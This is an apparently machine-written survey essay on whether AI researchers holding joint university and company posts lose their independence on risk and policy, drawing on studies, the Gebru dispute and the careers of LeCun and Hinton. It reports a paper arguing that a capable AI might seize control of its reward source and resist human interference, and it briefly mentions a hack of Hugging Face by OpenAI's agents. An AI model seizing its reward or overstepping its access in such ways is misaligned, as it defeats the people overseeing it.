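# Do joint industry and academic posts compromise AI researchers' independence on risk and policy?

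## What joint posts are and how common industry ties have become

Many of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work for both universities and technology companies. Some hold a professorship and a company salary at the same time, while others move between the two over a career. Governments appoint these researchers to advisory bodies and journalists quote them on the dangers of AI, often as independent experts. Their independence is disputed. A company that supplies a researcher's pay, data or computing power has a stake in what that researcher finds and says, and industry money has biased results in other fields, such as tobacco research. Professors with company roles reply that these roles give them resources few universities can offer, and that they remain free to publish.

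A researcher with a *joint post*, or dual affiliation, holds a university position and a paid company role at the same time. More broadly, an *industry tie* is any link to a company that could affect a researcher's judgement, including employment, funding, shares, a board seat, consulting and collaboration.

### How joint posts work

In July 2018, Facebook, now Meta, described a well-known version of the joint post, which it called the "dual affiliation model". Its AI research group, FAIR, was then opening laboratories near universities and hiring professors who kept their university posts. According to Facebook (2018), these researchers split their time between FAIR and a university, continued to teach and advise graduate students, and published regularly. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, also worked at New York University, Joelle Pineau at McGill, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv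 Batra at Georgia Tech. The company also promised millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, and compared the model to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work.

Some professors with joint posts spent most of their time at the company. LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, and Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor, spent most of his there while still advising students. Jessica Hodgins was to lead the company's Pittsburgh laboratory and work part time at Carnegie Mellon, Fortune (2018) reported. LeCun defended the arrangement to reporters, saying that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, as GeekWire recounted. Ben Recht of Berkeley and two other professors responded in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", arguing that the arrangement harmed students and held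 back research. LeCun had joined Facebook in December 2013, and Fortune (2025) relayed news in November 2025 that he planned to leave and start his own company.

A professor may also take leave and keep a chair to return to, as Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington did when he went to the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Another may work one day a week for a company and four for the university. A paid seat on an advisory board or a board of directors takes even less time, though a director owes the company a legal duty of loyalty. A professor who founds a company and stays on the faculty may own shares whose value regulation can raise or lower. Some founders take part in policy debates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) identified undeclared company ties for five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on AI policy, including cofounders of World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks.

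*Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), which drew on conversations about the state of the field, reported that joint appointments were increasing, that professors were spending a larger share of their time at companies, and that some appointments had no end date. Even professors on a 20/80 split, who worked at a company about one day a week, were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. They may therefore have some of the same confidentiality duties as full-time employees.

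### Conflict of interest, and what a tie could change

A person has a *conflict of interest* when others rely on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than normal. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, take this definition from the professional ethics literature and stress that having such an interest does not mean acting on it. A professor who draws a company salary and advises a government on AI law has a conflict even if the advice would have been the same without the salary. Misconduct would require something more, such as hiding the salary or slanting the advice.

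The situation still deserves attention because a pattern can be clear across many people even though outsiders can rarely check whether one person's judgement has shifted. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded only by industry were seven times more likely than studies with no industry funding to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

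An industry tie could affect a researcher in four ways. It could change which topics they study, because a company's data, computing power and grants suit some questions better than others. It could limit what they publish, through confidentiality terms or the company's review of drafts. It could restrain what they say in public, even without a written rule, if they feel loyal to the company or worry about their job. It could also change their opinions, through years spent among colleagues who share one view.

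These effects can occur separately. A scientist might choose every topic freely but still need permission to publish, or might think the risks of AI are grave but keep quiet about them. Much of the argument over joint posts concerns only one or two of the four effects. Malik was discussing topics and publication when he told Axios that researchers at Facebook set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Simon DeDeo, a Carnegie Mellon professor and critic of corporate laboratories, discussed only topics. In his example, an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social media company might study whether people who post sad things use its product for longer.

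Opinion is the hardest of the four to trace to a tie because of the *selection effect*, which arises when companies hire or fund people who already hold certain views. Suppose a survey found that researchers with company posts worry less about AI than those without. Working at a company may have reassured them, but companies may also prefer to hire people who were never worried, and worried people may turn down offers or resign. The survey results would be the same in each case. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' output before and after they join a company, and at least one study of joint posts has done this.

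### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives a much-disputed count of industry ties and compares how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies did. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

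In 1954, after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer and demand for cigarettes fell, the tobacco industry placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. It also set up a research fund, later the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that science was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people choosing projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. The industry's motive stayed hidden until litigation brought out the companies' internal documents in 1998.

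The Abdallas identify four aims that funding served in this history, and they look for a parallel to each among technology companies. One aim was to appear socially responsible, and their modern parallel is the Partnership on AI. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded it in 2016 to study good practice, but some non-profit members came to feel that they had no power in it.

Another aim was to influence the events and decisions of universities. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its support for a law conference at Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A former Toronto president and dean of law was a director of the tobacco company Imasco. For technology, the Abdallas looked at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its ethics workshops had at least one organiser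 with a current or recent affiliation to a large technology company. The exception, on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

The third aim was to influence the questions individual scientists ask. The Abdallas cite leaked documents in which Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone". The fourth was to find "receptive academics who can be leveraged". Here they cite press reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. This fourth aim amounts to using the selection effect deliberately. A funder who seeks out people who already agree gains by helping them reach a wider audience, without having to change anyone's mind.

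To measure how common industry ties were, Mohamed Abdalla and his brother took the faculty lists of the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and searched professors' public records for awards, grants, student fellowships and jobs from fourteen companies. Abdalla said in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) that the list of companies came from conversations with researchers in his department, and that adding more companies could only strengthen the result. The ethics group in the table is made up of professors with at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

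| Faculty group | Professors | Direct funding from Big Tech, of those with known records | Any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs, of those with known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With an AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary published after 2015 on the social effects of AI. They found 17 position papers, and 10 of them had at least one author with a financial tie to one of the companies at some point.

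The 52% figure excludes 118 professors whose public records were too thin to classify. The share of the whole faculty that had received Big Tech money could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 118 had, to 73%, if all of them had. The count also includes ties from any stage of a career, so a summer internship twenty years ago counts the same as a current salary.

The comparison between groups matters more, because the paper presents funding as a way for companies to gain influence over AI ethicists in particular. The share with direct funding is 58% both in the ethics group and among AI faculty as a whole. This is slightly higher than in computer science generally, but the difference may only reflect the companies' commercial interest in AI, a confounding factor that the Abdallas point out. The ethics group has the highest share with ties of any kind, but it includes only 33 people, so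 the gap is weak evidence that companies target ethicists.

The study also did not measure anyone's views or compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors. A tie to a company does not reliably show what a researcher thinks of it. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, interned at Google in 2017, which would count as a tie under his own method, but he told Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, that his disillusionment with the company began there.

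The Abdallas acknowledge most of this. They write that four elite universities cannot represent all academics. They also call the tobacco analogy polarising and imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to show than a death from smoking. They keep the analogy to provoke a gut reaction in readers who thought peer review was enough protection. The Abdallas say they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit has forced the companies to release their files, as the tobacco cases did, but they claim that money distorts research through incentives, whatever the funder intends.

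Williams reported that academics at another conference nevertheless rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That criticism has some force against the paper's rhetoric, since the comparison with Project Whitecoat suggests a plot, but little against its counts, which don't depend on one. The counts show that financial ties to a handful of companies were common in four leading departments by 2020, but not what effect those ties had.

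### Papers, money, models and jobs

Later studies cover far more of the field, usually by using the affiliations listed on papers. Bosten and Kleinberg did this for 58,687 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, published between 2000 and 2024. They found that 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers had industry authors alone, so company researchers in this field usually publish with academics. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 80% of joint papers have an academic first author. The first author normally does the writing, but the order of names doesn't show who proposed the question or paid for the computers.

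The rise in NLP does not hold for AI in general. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and found that the share with an industry author has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The share has hardly changed among preprints, the drafts that researchers post online before peer review. The yearly counts in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) work out to 38% of AI preprints with a clear affiliation having an industry author in 2021, and 35% in 2025. About a third of the preprints had no clear affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal checked a sample of these by hand, and applying their results to the rest of that group changes the overall figures to roughly 35% and 36%.

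Companies' share of AI papers can fall even if their role in the field does not. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI has become more profitable, firms may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If so, paper counts will increasingly understate what companies do.

Direct funding is rarer than shared authorship, or at least researchers report it less often. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten top conferences. The share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in the mid-2010s to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Better resources, better-known authors or more fashionable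 topics could all explain part of that gap.

The funding figures are a lower bound, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge support and may not think of free computing time or access to a model as funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers also differ in whether they declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data as competing interests.

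Companies lead academia by much more in building AI systems than in writing papers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, five to collaborations between companies and universities, and one to academia alone. The research group Epoch AI selected the models by hand, so the exact percentage (91.6%) means less than the size of the gap. An academic who wants to study the most capable models can hardly avoid some dealings with a company.

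Hiring also favours industry, though less than it did in 2022. A 2023 paper in *Science*, summarised by Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, found that about 70% of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. According to Stanford HAI, the share of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada going to industry reached 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% by 2024. The number entering industry still rose slightly over that period, from 280 to 288, but the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145.

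Joint posts are harder to count than other industry ties because, in most of these datasets, a paper by a professor who also works for a company looks much like a paper with one university author and one company author. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in NLP research, told annotators to look up each person's current roles and gave them a separate "DUAL" label for people with simultaneous university and company jobs. The broadest figure comes from an analysis of 22 million articles across all disciplines, which Bosten and Kleinberg cite. Among authors who listed several affiliations, fewer than 5% in any discipline combined a university with a company. However, more than a fifth of the affiliations in that dataset were unknown, and the rate in AI could well be higher because companies have recruited professors so openly.

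## How company roles change what researchers study and publish

The best evidence on whether joint posts change researchers' topics comes from *I, Google* (2023) by Yue, a business scholar then at Harvard. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper, then compared the papers each wrote with university colleagues and with company colleagues in the same year.

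At the leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations within five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. But companies recruit people whose work is already widely cited. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* discusses a model in which the most-cited scientists about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than scientists with average citations ten years into theirs.

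Comparing papers by the same person removes much of this selection effect. In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau wrote about the reliability of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with company colleagues, and about controlling a smart wheelchair with only university colleagues. Her talent and fame were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain a difference in citations. Yue also accounted for differences between universities and in co-authors' experience. The sample had 77,847 researcher-paper pairs, about 47,000 of which were old enough to have five years of citations.

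After these adjustments, company involvement was still associated with 12% to 44% more citations relative to the field, depending on the statistical method. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences in who joins companies. The gain was larger among the most-cited papers, where a paper written wholly under company affiliations was 54% more likely to be in the top 5%.

Papers written wholly under company affiliations were also 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science and 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine. Only about 5% of the papers were in medicine, so that is a drop of roughly half. The share in biochemistry was about three-quarters lower, and the share in physics was a tenth lower.

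### How a joint post can raise impact and redirect work

Yue explains these results with a simple model. Each possible project has a value to science, S, and a value to the firm, F. A university researcher picks the project with the highest S, and a company researcher picks the one with the highest F. The finished paper's scientific quality is the chosen project's S, but the company also supplies data, computers and engineers, which multiply that quality by a factor R.

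Suppose a professor has two ideas, and that R is 1.5.

| Invented project | Value to science (S) | Value to the firm (F) | Quality if done at the university | Quality if done at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a rare disease from scans | 10 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Shrinking a speech recogniser to fit on a phone | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

The professor picks the disease project at the university and publishes a paper of quality 10, but picks the phone project at the company and publishes a paper of quality 12. The company's paper has 20% more scientific impact, but nobody has worked on the disease. If R were below 1.25, the company's paper would have less impact than the university's. The best result, a paper of quality 15, requires company-scale resources without the company's priorities. This is one argument for public computing power.

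Sometimes the same project is the top priority for both the company and science, so science loses nothing when the company's priorities decide what gets studied. Yue's example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 work at Google on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier, but Google's computers and its speech and image data let Hinton's team extend it to neural networks at scale. Google wanted efficient models, and the work also continued Hinton's academic research.

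The topic results are weaker evidence that company jobs redirect research than one might infer from the model. A professor with two employers can do the disease project at the university and the phone project at the company. Pineau, for instance, tended to work on healthcare at McGill. Because Yue compared papers within a single year, Yue could measure how people divided their work between employers, but not whether they gave up medical research when they took a company job. Yue acknowledges that researchers may also match their ideas to an employer, and so calls the citation gain a conditional correlation.

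Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific quality. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers increasingly cite other company-funded papers, which could raise citation counts without the work being better. Yue's figures come from a 2023 draft of a study that later became a chapter of a dissertation, *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation* (2024). The dissertation's abstract still reports a positive effect on scientific impact.

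Yue measured citations and subject areas, not opinions about AI risk. The subject labels are so broad that a paper on keeping AI under human control and one on targeting advertisements could both count as computer science.

Researchers who leave universities altogether seem to change more. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US employment records and found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. A professor who keeps a university post still has a reason to publish, so the result may not apply to joint posts.

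### The corporate capture critique

Some critics argue that looking at individual careers misses the larger problem of *corporate capture*, in which companies have come to set the field's questions and standards through money, data and computing power.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now heads the Signal Foundation, made the best-known version of this argument. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and less from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. A handful of companies own those resources, and few academics can pay the market price for access. In later online posts, Whittaker wrote that academics get access free or at a discount by tying themselves to large technology companies, and gave dual affiliation as one way to do this.

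Depending on a company can narrow the questions a researcher studies. A researcher who needs a company's computers next year has a reason to avoid projects that might annoy the company. Even one who never thinks about this will tend to choose problems that suit the company's data and tools. Whittaker argues that, over time, research that would reveal the harms of AI becomes harder to do, and the people who do it become easier to sideline. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military funded much of American science, shaped what academics studied and punished some who dissented.

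In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to lawmaking. They object that dual affiliation lets scholars draw high company salaries while publishing under a university's name, and argue that research shaped this way can lend authority to the industry's case against regulation. They base these claims about universities on earlier writing, including Whittaker's. For their own data, they searched 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence on regulation.

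In an earlier study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They found that 96% of the papers promoted performance as a value and 84% promoted efficiency. Two-thirds mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and 98% mentioned no possible harm. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that the share of these papers with a corporate author or funder rose from 43% to 79% over the same decade.

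These figures show that the field paid little attention to harm while its company ties were growing, but not that the ties caused the neglect. Almost none of the papers in the sample mentioned harm, whether or not they had company ties, so the neglect must have other causes as well. Company ties more plausibly influence research through the standards used to judge it. If researchers judge a method by its performance on very large datasets, whoever owns the largest datasets and computers has an advantage.

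Research on AI's harms is a harder test for the critique, because the researchers have chosen to study uncomfortable questions. Large technology companies have sponsored the main venue for this work, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined a 2021 paper in which a Northeastern University team audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and the team agreed to test only criteria the company had set. Four of the audit paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including its chief executive.

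The arrangement let the team see source code and design details that companies usually keep secret, but Pymetrics decided which faults the auditors could look for. Young and colleagues object that by publishing the paper, the conference in effect certified the product to the public. The audit is the clearest example in the capture literature of researchers getting access in exchange for a narrower question, and readers can check the terms in the paper.

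Defenders of company ties reply that important work would not happen without company resources. Yue's results support them, as does *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which examined 25 years of publications. Papers written entirely by company researchers tended to attract more attention than papers by academics, while academic teams produced more novel work. But mixed teams struggled to match the novelty of academic teams and looked more like company teams. That fits the critics' view that the company's priorities tend to take precedence when the two sides work together.

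Other evidence counts against the critics. Meding and Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, analysed almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences. Company papers took up fashionable topics about two years before academic papers did, which suggests that industry leads the field's agenda. However, company papers were no less likely than academic papers to consider social impact. If companies generally steered their researchers away from questions about harm, their papers should have considered social impact less often. Companies might still discourage the few projects that threaten their own products, but averages over thousands of papers would not reveal this. The evidence for it comes from disputes inside companies.

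### Google, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine and which now underlie chatbots. They warned about the energy used in training, the prejudices that models absorb from internet text, and readers' tendency to take fluent text as a sign of understanding.

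In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet these and other conditions. Gebru also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in a message to an internal mailing list. On December 2, a manager replied that Google accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately, and cited that message as conduct unbecoming a manager. Gebru denied having resigned and called this a dismissal.

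Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had sent it for review a day before the conference deadline, though the rules required two weeks' notice. Colleagues answered that Google had often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally checked for trade secrets, not missing citations. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest.

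Later that month, Reuters reported a policy that made Dean's account harder to accept as the whole story, though the paper's quality was open to reasonable debate. During 2020, Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a paper on content recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, told its authors to strike a positive tone but added that they need not hide from real challenges.

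Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly used automated scripts to search old messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, and said afterwards that the aim had been to raise concerns about race and gender and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because an employer may have a real security complaint against someone it also wants to silence. Mitchell's dismissal is therefore weaker evidence of control over research than the review of the paper itself.

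The paper still came out, at FAccT in March 2021. Bender and a doctoral student at the University of Washington did not need Google's permission, and Gebru had left. Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the paper included a note that some of the seven authors had removed their names because their employer required it. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship that spring, which is some evidence that sponsors did not control it. Gebru and Mitchell were full-time Google employees when the dispute began, and the authors with university posts were best able to publish.

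### DeepMind and Marcus Hutter

After Gebru's dismissal, Whittaker expected a clearer split between research at universities and at technology companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Joint posts make that split hard to make, because readers may not know which of a person's two employers backs a paper.

In August 2022, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of Oxford published an article in *AI Magazine* with Marcus Hutter. Hutter was both a senior scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and a professor at the Australian National University. The three considered a very capable AI that learns its goal from rewards. Such a system might discover that it could get the maximum reward by seizing control of the reward's source, and would then have a reason to stop people from interfering. They thought a catastrophe was likely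 under the assumptions they listed.

The article named DeepMind as one of Hutter's affiliations, and press coverage in September presented the article as a warning from a DeepMind researcher. DeepMind responded that it had not been involved in the work and that the authors had asked for a correction. It said many of its staff held professorships and did separate research through their universities. Google also said Hutter had done the work in a university role.

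Hutter published an alarming conclusion about AI without being suppressed or losing his company job, and his academic post seems to have given him more freedom. But the company could choose which of a professor's papers carried its name. If the article had been reassuring, DeepMind would have had less reason to correct the record. Joint posts can therefore protect a researcher's freedom to publish while leaving the public unsure what the company's own research has found.

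### Tighter control since 2025

Commercial interests have since gained more influence over what gets published. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers said the company was reluctant to release findings that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models compare poorly with competitors. One employee said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and DeepMind said it published hundreds of papers a year.

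Meta had long used the freedom to publish as an argument for its joint posts. In October 2025, *The Information* reported that Meta had upset researchers at FAIR, its AI research group, by adding another layer of review for their papers. The extra review weakens the promise of regular publication that Meta made to universities in 2018, though it does not show that Meta suppressed any particular result.

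*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that this had contributed to at least two employees leaving. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for solutions because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and studied disruption as well as benefits. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, was also a professor at Duke.

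If *Wired*'s sources were right, this is a more serious kind of control than an embargo on technical methods. A company has an ordinary business reason to keep its methods secret, because a rival might gain from knowing how a model works. Research on unemployment has little value to a competitor, but governments need it to make policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much research a company holds back, because they see only the papers it releases.

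A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned what staff may tell outside experts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reported the researchers' reply that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported their warning that the dismissals could have a chilling effect on other employees. Professors who have signed a company's confidentiality terms could face the same problem.

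## Whether an industry role explains what a researcher says about AI risk

Researchers with company ties may keep quiet about AI's dangers or come to believe those dangers are small, and people who hear only their public statements often cannot tell which. The difference matters for *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. There is no agreed method for estimating that risk, so governments and journalists rely heavily on the judgement of well-known experts.

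### Geoffrey Hinton and self-censorship

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, worked part-time at Google for a decade, according to WHDH. He resigned in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. Hinton denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly", DW reported.

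*Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out about risks* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Hinton's friend and co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thought Hinton could have spoken out from inside Google but was too loyal to do it. In Startup Daily, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed two years earlier, described the best-qualified researchers as "gagged, implicitly/culturally if not directly censored", by short-term profit.

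Hinton later gave a different account of his departure. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He said he left because he was old and could no longer program well, and that his wish to talk about risk at a meeting affected only the exact date. His boss had offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked. Hinton declined because he thought anyone who took a company's money would be influenced by its interests and would "inevitably" censor themselves.

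The two accounts differ on why Hinton left Google but agree on how his salary influenced him. Google didn't have to forbid anything, so this kind of influence leaves no evidence such as a rejected draft or a warning email. Hinton is a credible witness to it, since he speaks well of Google and has no obvious grievance. But when the interviewer asked what he had been unable to say there, he gave no specific example.

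Hinton's beliefs about AI risk changed while he worked at Google. In 2021 he thought that robots taking over was "a very long way off", according to Daily Times. By 2023 he thought machines might soon be more intelligent than people, partly because PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. His job may have kept him quiet, but it also gave him an early look at the systems that alarmed him.

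### Yann LeCun before, during and after Meta

Critics of LeCun suspect that his job as Meta's chief AI scientist affected his opinions as well as his public statements. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone could download and alter them. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could have restricted Meta more than most companies. Meta therefore stood to gain if lawmakers thought the danger was imaginary. In October 2024, LeCun, who also had a university chair and a Turing Award, called worries about AI's existential threat "complete B.S.", according to a TechCrunch article that Longterm Wiki archives.

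LeCun had held the core of this view since his first weeks in the job. When Facebook appointed him in late 2013, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away". He said researchers had repeatedly thought they had a solution, only to find they were driving in fog towards a brick wall. He used the same image in a February 2014 interview, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), and added that he didn't really believe in the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will at some point grow explosively. He argued that progress that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

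Both interviews took place after he had accepted Facebook's offer. A statement from the previous ten years, when he was a professor at New York University (NYU) with no Facebook salary, would be a better test. Still, his reasons came from decades of disappointed hopes in AI, which he is unlikely to have picked up in two months at Facebook. A more natural explanation is the selection effect, in which Facebook hired someone who already doubted that very intelligent machines were near.

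LeCun's tone did harden during his years at Facebook. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, he said that dangerous machines were very far off but that existential risk was a problem "we have to take very seriously". By 2016 he was calling an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely, in a post. Muehlhauser (2016) quoted and disputed that post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would lead it to dominate others. The essay's byline named both NYU and Facebook.

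Meta's interests could explain the change in tone, but so could the course of the debate, as AI risk went from a niche concern to the subject of proposed legislation while LeCun argued with his opponents in public.

LeCun also contradicted his employer. While Meta was spending billions on large language models, he said publicly that they would not lead to human-level intelligence. As he left, he said the company's published test results for Llama 4 had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But he defended Meta on other subjects. TIME's *Yann LeCun* described him "vociferously" defending the company's use of AI against hate speech on Facebook, which had drawn intense criticism.

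LeCun also influenced Meta, helping to create the commercial interest that supposedly shaped his views on risk. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and LeCun argued vehemently for release before Mark Zuckerberg agreed.

After leaving Meta at the end of 2025, LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun blamed recent incidents, including the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents, on badly designed test environments and poor oversight.

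If Meta's salary had been the only thing keeping LeCun from changing his opinion, he should have been freer to change it by then, but he went straight to another company. He founded and chairs AMI Labs, which raised €890 million in its first funding round, according to *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026). The company is building "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, on the premise that language models are a dead end. Axios also noted in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that his work there reflects his view of today's models. If language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, they are less dangerous and AMI Labs is a better investment.

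He also kept his NYU post, so he exchanged one joint post for another. Someone who has defended a position in public for twelve years has reasons to stick to it whoever employs them. His record is more consistent with his employers suiting his existing scepticism than with Meta causing it, but it doesn't rule out that Meta made him more certain.

Surveys could in principle show whether company researchers as a group worry less than academics. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. That figure combines academics with company staff, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differ. Even a survey that separated them would have to account for the selection effect.

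### Fei-Fei Li and California's SB 1047

In August 2024, Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Li is a Stanford professor who co-directed the university's institute for human-centred AI. She also built ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in neural networks.

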